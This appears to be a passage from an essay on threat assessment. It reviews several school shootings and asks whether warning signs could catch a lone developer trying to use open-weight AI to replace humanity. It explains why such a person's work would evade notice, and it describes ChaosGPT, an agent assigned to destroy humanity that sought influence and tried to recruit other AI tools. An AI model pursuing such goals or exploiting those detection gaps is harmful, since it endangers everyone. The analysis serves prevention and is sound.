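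The text that spread on social media right after the shooting may be this document or a version of it, but only the one from her room has a clear origin. WPR's *Investigators recovered 2 handguns from Madison school shooting* (2024) reported that police were still trying to authenticate the circulating text. The city's acting police chief, John Patterson, said the writings and videos that police recovered would have led any average person to conclude that violence was likely, but there is no public evidence that anyone saw them beforehand.

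She was much more open with strangers online. WPR's *Father of Madison shooter at Abundant Life Christian School charged criminally* (2025) describes Florida court records showing that she exchanged messages with a 22-year-old man about their shared enthusiasm for mass shootings. A message she sent in May 2024 apparently referred to her father's handguns. Florida police arrested the man in 2025 and accused him of plotting several attacks of his own. A California judge had already ordered another of her contacts to surrender his guns.

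The people who knew most about her interest in killing were therefore among the least likely to report it, as on the Jokela attacker's forum. After the attack, the authorities found other people who might have been dangerous through her messages, so police who investigate such an attacker should trace online contacts quickly, even when the attacker is dead and there will be no trial.

Her father knew that she had cut herself and said she wanted to die, and at one point he locked up every knife in the house. Madison365's *Police arrest father of Abundant Life shooter* adds that Madison police had told him about her "high-risk" online behaviour in June 2022, but does not explain what it was. He still bought guns for her because he saw shooting as a way to connect with her. The Jokela attacker's parents had doubts about their son's interest in shooting but hoped it would make him less withdrawn.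 In both families, a hobby that seemed to help an unhappy teenager also provided the means to kill. A therapist or police officer who hears that a teenager is suicidal should ask what guns are in the house and who can open the safe.

Eleven days before the attack, the father texted a friend that his daughter would shoot him if he left the safe open. He told detectives that they had probably been arguing and that he would have acted if he had been concerned. His explanation is plausible, because parents often joke like this about teenagers, though the text is alarming in hindsight. Her suicidal statements and self-harm were a much better reason to keep guns away from her, and that was clear at the time.

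Prosecutors charged him with giving a minor access to dangerous weapons and contributing to her delinquency. Rae and Dunk (2026), in *Father charged for daughter's actions in school shooting pleads not guilty*, reported his plea in October and suggested that the case could set a precedent in Wisconsin. His trial is due to begin on 8 March 2027, according to Conley (2026) in *Trial set for father of Abundant Life school shooter*. A conviction might make parents more careful with guns, but it might also make frightened parents slower to call the police about a child they have already let use one.

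### The disputed evidence about Sandy Hook

In December 2012, a 20-year-old man killed his mother at home in Newtown, Connecticut, and then shot dead 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School before killing himself. Two pieces of evidence may show that he was hostile to life and that warnings were missed, but both are uncertain.

One is a set of recordings from a defunct YouTube channel. The speaker says that he disagrees with efilists on several points but supports them because he hates "life and value". Baumgartner treats the channel as the attacker's, while Pozzoli says only that it allegedly belonged to him. Even if the recordings are genuine, the remarks that Pozzoli quotes express an attitude but no intention to hurt anyone, so a viewer would have had little basis for calling the police.

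The other is a possible tip to Newtown police in 2008. FBI files released in 2017 include a man's statement that he had warned them about a plan to kill children at the school, and that they told him the guns belonged to the attacker's mother and they could do nothing. If this is accurate, it was a more specific warning than anyone gave at Jokela or Madison. But it is one man's account, recorded after the massacre, and should not count as established leakage unless evidence from 2008 confirms it.

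### Was hatred of humanity the motive?

If a belief about humanity drives an attack, it should help explain the target. It does for R.I.S.E., whose target was nearly everyone, and for the Palm Springs bombing. The three school attackers attacked schools they attended or had attended as children. Hatred of all people doesn't explain why they chose those schools, but a personal grievance or a wish to copy Columbine could. This is only a rough test, because young attackers may also choose a school because they know it well.

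R.I.S.E. is the clearest case of an idea shaping a plan. Nothing suggests that its founders wanted to die, and their scheme makes sense only if some people live to enjoy the result. Their idealism is more doubtful, because Petaque and Braden describe the goal as a "master race", which suggests that the founders cared about power as well as nature. Koerner's remark that only drugs and sexual frustration could have produced such motives is a joke and shouldn't carry much weight.

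There is real evidence that the Jokela attacker acted on his beliefs. He had followed politics and extreme ideologies for years and had come to see violence as an acceptable way to improve society, which he told his family was his purpose in a farewell message. But someone who expects society to improve is hoping for a revolution, which some people must survive. During the attack he shouted that he would kill everyone, yet he also walked into one classroom, told the students to start breaking things, and left without shooting at any of them. That is hard to reconcile with a settled wish for humanity to end.

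Grievance explains part of the Jokela case too. The attacker and his parents reported years of bullying, and some teachers and students confirmed it, though others doubted that it amounted to bullying. The commission thought that a break-up with an online girlfriend, and his humiliation in front of their small forum, may have triggered the attack. The break-up can explain only the timing, because the plan in his diary dates from March and he met her in the summer.

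The personal explanation is stronger for the Madison attack. Bauer and Richmond report that Rupnow had struggled since her parents' divorce in 2022, and that her mother said a therapist had linked the divorce to post-traumatic stress disorder. The document from her room begins with humanity in general but soon turns to people who drink "like my own father" and to her mother's absence. Her written schedule for the attack ended with her own death. Her condemnation of humanity seems to have grown out of anger at her parents and a wish to die that she had already expressed. Patterson was more cautious and said that the police might never fully understand Rupnow's motive.

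All three school attackers killed themselves, but suicidal intent is far too common to fully explain their attacks. The Jokela attacker expected to die but also made plans for university and the following summer. He may have been undecided until very late. At about ten the night before the attack, he wrote to an online contact that he would have to think about it. Another conversation that evening might have changed his mind, regardless of his beliefs about humanity.

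Hatred of humanity was therefore probably a frame at Madison and one motive among several at Jokela. The evidence about Sandy Hook is too poor to support either reading, and the state's attorney who investigated the shooting found no clear motive. A belief that serves only as a frame can still be dangerous. Someone angry with a father or a few classmates has a limited number of enemies, but the belief that all people are filth makes everyone an enemy. It can also make a private humiliation feel like a cause worth dying for, which is close to what TRAP-18 means by a personal grievance combined with moral outrage.

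### Copying earlier attackers

Imitation has the best documentary support of all these explanations. The Finnish commission found that the Jokela attacker had copied much of his manifesto and diary from earlier school killers, along with several details of the Columbine attack. SchoolShooters.info's page on him, *Pekka-Eric Auvinen*, traces his favourite theme, natural selection, to one of the Columbine attackers. His texts are therefore weaker evidence of his own beliefs.

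Copied words can still express a sincere belief. The commission's account suggests that he was interested in extremist politics before he became interested in school shootings, so he may have held the ideas before he found a model for acting on them. The order is unclear in the Madison case, but Rupnow's written admiration for school shooters is good evidence of their influence, and much better evidence than the band T-shirt that Baumgartner compares with one worn by a Columbine attacker.

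A model that attackers imitate need not be authentic. The Palm Springs bomber believed the disputed Sandy Hook recordings were genuine and, as Pozzoli points out, posted his own audio monologue in the same manner. Pozzoli also observes that the Sandy Hook attacker tried to destroy evidence before the attack and showed little interest in publicity, so the bomber had to invent much of the resemblance.

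Pozzoli suggests that researchers could learn more by studying how attackers use media than by classifying their ideologies, and proposes comparisons with "revenge against society" attacks in China and similar violence in Japan and South Korea. These would provide many more cases, though hating one's society is not the same as wanting humanity to end. Imitation is easier for an assessor to observe than belief. When someone starts collecting an attacker's writings, copying his phrases or celebrating the anniversary of his crime, a friend can notice the change. The Jokela attacker celebrated such an anniversary in April 2007, but he did so in his diary, where a friend might not have seen it.

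## Whether the method would work on a solitary AI developer

The attackers at Palm Springs, Jokela and Madison all needed a weapon and a place to use it, but a solitary AI developer who wants humanity to end, or to be replaced by machines, might need only computers and time. Owen, a hypothetical 34-year-old programmer, works from home. He has decided that AI should replace people, and he spends his evenings altering a powerful model and directing it towards that goal.

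There seems to be no confirmed case of anyone like Owen making a serious attempt. The nearest is ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous YouTuber launched in 2023 with the stated goal of destroying humanity, but it looks more like a stunt. Judging whether threat assessment would catch Owen therefore means comparing him with other kinds of attacker.

### What one person could do in December 2026

Owen could not train a leading model from scratch, because that takes a data centre and a great deal of money. He could start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, and by six or seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17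 benchmarks, puts the gap at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. The figure from private tests is probably the better guide, because developers can train a model, knowingly or not, on questions that are already online.

Hardware limits him more than access does. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because small models are often tuned to benchmarks. The largest open-weight models don't fit on such a card. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3, which a Chinese company released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times what the card has.

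AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do much of Owen's programming. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. But Sumner works for Anthropic and used a version of the model that was not yet public. Translation also suits agents unusually well because the new program can be checked against the old one, and Owen would have nothing similar to check his work against. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks in November, none met the standard it expects of employees.

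Owen is therefore very unlikely to build a superintelligence at home, but he might do serious damage by more ordinary means. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model had turned newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks would fall far short of ending humanity, and the companies and governments defending against him would have models several months ahead of his. Nobody has a credible estimate of the chance that one person could do greater damage. That chance is probably very small today, but it depends on the best model available to download, so it can rise even if Owen's skills don't improve.

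### Five conditions

For threat assessment to stop Owen, five things have to be true:

1. He reveals what he intends.
2. Somebody hears or reads it.
3. That person sees what it means and passes it on.
4. His preparations look different from lawful work.
5. There is time to act, and the law allows it.

When a lone attacker says nothing about his plans, unusual preparations can sometimes still alert others, as the chemical orders might have done before the Palm Springs bombing. Otherwise, if any step in the process fails, usually nobody stops him.

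### Would he tell anyone?

A solitary AI developer might well reveal his intentions, because people with a grand cause often want an audience. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. He then sent newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto against industrial society. This led to his arrest because his estranged brother David recognised the language and arguments and, after months of anguish, went to the authorities, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

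Someone who expects humanity to end has an extra reason to explain himself early, because nobody will be left to read a posthumous manifesto. Owen may not care whether people understand him, though, or he may think of the machines as his audience. Still, a long project would give him many chances to confide in somebody when he is discouraged. On average, lone attackers start talking about their convictions years before they act.

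Kaczynski's case is less encouraging than it first appears. His manifesto helped the FBI catch him, but it came out 17 years after his first bomb, too late to serve as a warning. His brother David already had letters in similar language, which showed what Kaczynski believed but gave David no reason to suspect him of the bombings until the manifesto appeared. Kaczynski would have loathed Owen's project, but he is a useful comparison because he was capable and patient and worked alone.

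Schuurman and colleagues could establish that only 26% of their 55 cases had taken steps to keep the plot secret, which they call their most surprising finding. They also warn that the few who are careful may be the most dangerous and the hardest to find. Most people in their sample used guns or bombs, often with little training. Anyone with a real chance of doing what Owen wants would have unusual ability, and perhaps unusual discipline. The high rates of leakage may therefore come from people quite unlike Owen.

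### Would anyone hear him?

A plot with human helpers can fail because one of them reports it, as recruits did to the founders of R.I.S.E. in 1972. Even supposedly lone attackers can have helpers. Among those Schuurman and colleagues studied, 29% had help with preparation and 16% with planning. Owen can give much of this work to AI agents. If they run on his own computer, no other person is involved in that work who might have second thoughts and call the police.

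A hosted AI service could partly replace those human witnesses. The company has a record of what the developer asked for, and a man who works with a chatbot every day for a year may explain himself to it more fully than to a friend. Investigators had no comparable record of Kaczynski's thoughts while he was at large. OpenAI said in April that it had improved ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. That might be the only way a relative of someone as isolated as Owen would hear anything, but he would have to choose to name one.

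The record helps only if a reviewer recognises a danger in it. OpenAI's April list of uses it may prohibit includes weapons development and the destruction of systems but does not mention building an AI to replace humanity. A reviewer might conclude that Owen was a programmer with odd philosophical interests. The company's rule also allows calling the police only if the risk is imminent and credible.

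If Owen runs an open-weight model privately, no company has a record of his use. The model will be some months behind the leading ones, but many people accept that for innocent reasons such as cost, privacy or curiosity, so the lack of a record is little reason to suspect him.

### Would the listener understand?

In parts of the technology industry, Owen could tell another programmer at a party that AI ought to replace humanity without causing much surprise. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a gathering of "AI successionists", who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that holding it back would be wrong, even if people die out as a result. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A WIRED extract on the Center for Genetics and Society's website describes an earlier symposium on the theme, held by the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella in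 a $30 million mansion.

Some eminent people hold related views. David A. Price, in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, names Google co-founder Larry Page and Richard Sutton, who won computer science's highest award in 2025. Price calls theirs a niche position with influential believers, while Samuel says it is not a fringe view. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label is too narrow. According to Torres, many more technologists want "posthumans" to take over from our species but reject successionism because they expect the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

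Resignation can sound much like approval. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said casually that he saw no alternative to humanity permanently losing control to a superintelligence, but added that he did not prefer this outcome. A listener who reported every such remark would report people who are worried about AI along with those who welcome it.

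As far as the published accounts show, none of these people has suggested doing what Owen is doing. They expect large companies to build the successor, and most would probably be horrified by a man trying to cause extinction from his spare room. But because they openly say that replacement would be good, the same opinion from Owen is almost useless as a warning sign. A listener should worry if he goes from saying "this should happen" to saying "I am going to make it happen", especially if he adds that nobody's consent matters. Other successionists are well placed to notice that change, just as peaceful efilists are on their own forums.

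Even an open announcement can be hard to interpret. The maker of ChaosGPT put the project on YouTube and Twitter as it ran. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model set its own next steps, and it used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. Its assigned goals included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. It looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever built, then began posting on Twitter to gain influence as a first step. Know Your Meme reports that it also tried and failed to recruit other AI tools, and that the first video got over 119,000 views.

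Read literally, the definition fits this disclosure about as completely as it could fit any, since it included a goal, a method and a running commentary. Hardly any sensible viewer would have called the police, and The Decoder described it as macabre or entertaining, depending on one's point of view. That reaction was reasonable because the software could do so little. If someone gave a 2026 agent the same instructions, it would matter much more whether they were sincere, but a video would be no better evidence of that.

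People find it easier to recognise a threat that involves a gun than one that involves an AI model, because they know what a gun can do. Investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an American army laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. In July 2008 he told his therapy group that he planned to get a gun and kill people before the police shot him. ABC News (2011) reports that he was then committed to a psychiatric ward against his will and took a fatal overdose two days after his release. According to Lawfare's summary, an expert panel authorised by a federal judge concluded that only this commitment had prevented a mass shooting. If a patient said instead that he was retraining a model to get rid of humanity, few therapists would know whether to worry about his plan, his mental health or neither.

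### Would his preparations stand out?

Owen differs most from a bomber in his preparation. Schuurman and colleagues found that 71% of the explosives in their cases were made with violence in mind, but that attackers had obtained only 47% of the firearms specifically for an attack. They conclude that buying a gun is a weaker warning sign than making a bomb, particularly where guns are easy to buy legally. Downloading a model, buying a graphics card and running agents overnight are weaker signs still, because huge numbers of programmers do the same things.

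Even the most alarming parts of Owen's work would have innocent counterparts. Security researchers write browser attacks to get the flaws fixed, and safety researchers train models to misbehave so they can study the result. Someone who found such files on his computer would need to know who he was working with and what he meant to do with the files. A researcher can usually point to an employer, a supervisor or a published paper, but many hobbyists can't, so working alone is not evidence of bad intent.

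A dangerous developer is easier to tell from an ordinary one when the work involves other people's property. Breaking into a company's network or stealing money to pay for computing is a crime whatever the motive. Renting a very large amount of computing power is legal but rare, so a supplier could reasonably ask what it was for. A project that stays small and on one machine might give outsiders no such chance to notice it.

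Owen has no employer who could look into his history and no security clearance to lose. An employer might have noticed more, but the Ivins case shows that this can make little difference. Ivins needed a security clearance to work with dangerous pathogens, and the panel found that his long history of mental problems should have disqualified him. Good Morning America quotes its conclusion that the information was "readily available in the medical record". The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that a psychiatrist who had treated him in the late 1970s immediately wondered whether he had sent the letters. The FBI had grown suspicious of him by 2004 but did not question any of his mental health providers until he was in hospital in 2008.

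The same investigation also shows the risk of treating expertise as a clue. In 2002 the attorney general publicly named another scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a person of interest. Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters, and the government later paid him almost $6 million to settle his privacy lawsuit. No court tested the case against Ivins either, because he died before prosecutors could charge him. The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic* objects to using his psychology as evidence of his guilt. A search for solitary programmers with bleak opinions would flag many innocent people.

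### Would there be time, and could the police act?

Kaczynski's campaign lasted so long that the investigation could go wrong for years and still succeed. AI agents may shorten the time available to catch an attacker. The conversion Sumner describes took 11 days, and a team of programmers working by hand would surely have needed far longer. If Owen can do in a month what would once have taken three years, he will have fewer conversations in which he might give himself away, and his friends will have less time to notice that he has changed. His ultimate goal would probably still take a long time, since nobody knows how to reach it, but he could cause lesser harms along the way.

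The police would have few powers over Owen at first. His opinions are lawful, and so is most private work on AI. American law generally punishes an attempted crime only if the person intends it and has taken a substantial step towards it, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that editing a model at home was a substantial step towards killing anyone. Conspiracy normally requires at least two people, and an AI agent is not a person. If he has broken into a computer system or threatened someone, officers have an ordinary crime to investigate. Otherwise they can knock on his door and ask to talk.

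Managing Owen would also be harder than managing a man with a handgun. The court orders that remove guns from dangerous people don't cover computers, and even if his were taken, he could download the same model again the next day. Other measures would suit his case much better. If he has lost his job, stopped sleeping and begun to think about suicide, a team can help with those problems without knowing anything about AI. That might be enough to end the project, because he has to keep wanting to work on it for months.

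### Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual"

Threat assessors accept that some attackers will get through. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what happens if a single person can do so much damage that missing even one attacker is intolerable. He uses "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. They include people moved by hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so those with pro-extinction views would be only part of the group.

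He argues that if a technology ever makes mass destruction easy enough, some of these people will use it, and punishment will not deter them even if they are certain to be caught. He calls a world where such a technology is within reach "vulnerable" and leaves open whether ours is one. His main examples are engineered disease and an imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone could make, and he doesn't claim that AI is such a technology.

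Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of dangerous people would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Suppose that disaster requires somewhere between 1 and 100,000 willing people, and that each of the five tenfold steps in this range is equally likely to contain the true number. Halving the number of willing people moves it down by only about 0.3 of a step, so the chance of disaster falls by about 0.3 divided by 5, or 6 percentage points. Threat assessment would therefore reduce the risk only slightly even if it stopped half of these people, which would be a very good result.

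Bostrom's general remedy is preventive policing reliable enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare. He says its feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether the authorities can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. Owen's preparations would be hard to see and hard to distinguish from such behaviour. As an example of the most intensive version, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI systems, which alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

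There are severe objections to such a system. A government could use it to crush any opposition, since nobody could organise without being seen. The people running it would hold enormous power, and some of them might belong to the apocalyptic residual themselves. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 people worldwide. Bostrom's proposal would blur intimate images and have people watch the officers, but he admits to writing almost nothing about the downsides, saying they are already well known. An otherwise admiring reader, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, urged him to reconsider the passage before publication.

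A small and speculative chance that someone like Owen could succeed does not justify anything close to this. Bostrom's more modest suggestions are better. For biology, he proposes background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. Hosted AI already resembles that arrangement, while releasing an open-weight model is more like selling the machine. Open release benefits research, competition and privacy. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a developer should test what the most malicious users could do with it before publishing it.

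### The cost of missing a few

A detection rate that sounds good may not be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people make independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of succeeding if nobody stops it. With no detection, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. If threat assessment stops 64% of attempts, each one's chance of success falls to 3.6%, but the chance of at least one success is still about 52%.

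| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success, at 10% per attempt | Chance of at least one success, at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 18% |
| 17.6% | 82% | 15% |
| 64% | 52% | 7% |
| 95% | 10% | 1% |
| 99.5% | 1% | 0.1% |

A service that stopped 64% of ordinary lone attacks would be very valuable, because each attack it prevented would save lives even if others succeeded. The same rate would give little protection if a single success would end humanity, because about 7 in 20 attempts would still not be prevented.

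The 64% is also a high estimate, because it measures only how often family or friends knew of a lone actor's intent in *Bombing Alone*, which covers the first two of the five conditions. The 17.6% in the second row, from Gill's data, is the share of leaked plots in which a report led to an arrest in time. Even that figure comes from plotters who were preparing for recognisable violence, which the police had clear powers to stop.

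The probabilities of the five conditions multiply, so a high success rate is very difficult to reach. If each condition held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the method would stop only 33% of attempts. To stop 64%, each would have to hold about 91% of the time, and to stop 95%, about 99%. For Owen, the third and fourth conditions probably have well under an 80% chance of holding.

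The assumption that the attempts are independent matters too. They might all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether the available models are capable enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every attempt nobody stops will succeed, because the models are capable enough, and a 90% chance that every attempt will fail, because they aren't. The risk with no detection is then only 10%. But stopping 64% of attempts leaves it at almost exactly 10%, because at least one of the 20 is nearly certain to get through. Even stopping 95% only reduces it to about 6%.

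### A workable partial use

Threat assessment could still catch some people like Owen, mainly those who are talkative or unhappy, or who use hosted tools. A team should open a case when someone says he intends to cause people's deaths, whether with a rifle or a computer, but not just because he thinks AI would be a better successor to humanity than our descendants.

AI companies could make a small change to their rules and require human review when a user says he has decided to end humanity and then asks for help with a project to do it, even if the plan seems absurd and has no date. The reviewer would look for signs that the user is sincere, such as months of work on the project or spending money he can't afford to lose. If the reviewer found such signs, the company would refer the user to a threat assessment team.

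Few such teams could judge what they received, so they would need a technical adviser to call, as police call a chemist about a suspicious powder. The adviser might say within an hour that the project was hopeless, that it was ordinary safety research, or that Owen had already got into a hospital's network. Even a hopeless project would deserve a visit if he sincerely wanted everyone dead, because a man who gives up on software may turn to a simpler method. One national team could serve many police forces, since the cases would be rare.

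People who work on AI also need someone to call about worries that fall short of an emergency. A successionist whose friend starts talking about plans of his own is unlikely to call a terrorism hotline, but might call an adviser who understands that the friend's opinions are common and wants to know what has changed.

The rest of the protection has to come from making a missed attempt less likely to succeed. Software companies can fix security holes faster, developers can test open-weight models more thoroughly before release, and the laboratories and suppliers that handle dangerous materials can check their customers. In the table, stopping 64% of attempts and cutting each attempt's chance of success from 10% to 1% leaves a 7% risk, compared with 10% if 95% of attempts are stopped but the chance of success stays at 10%. These defences would also work against someone who had never told anybody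 what he wanted.
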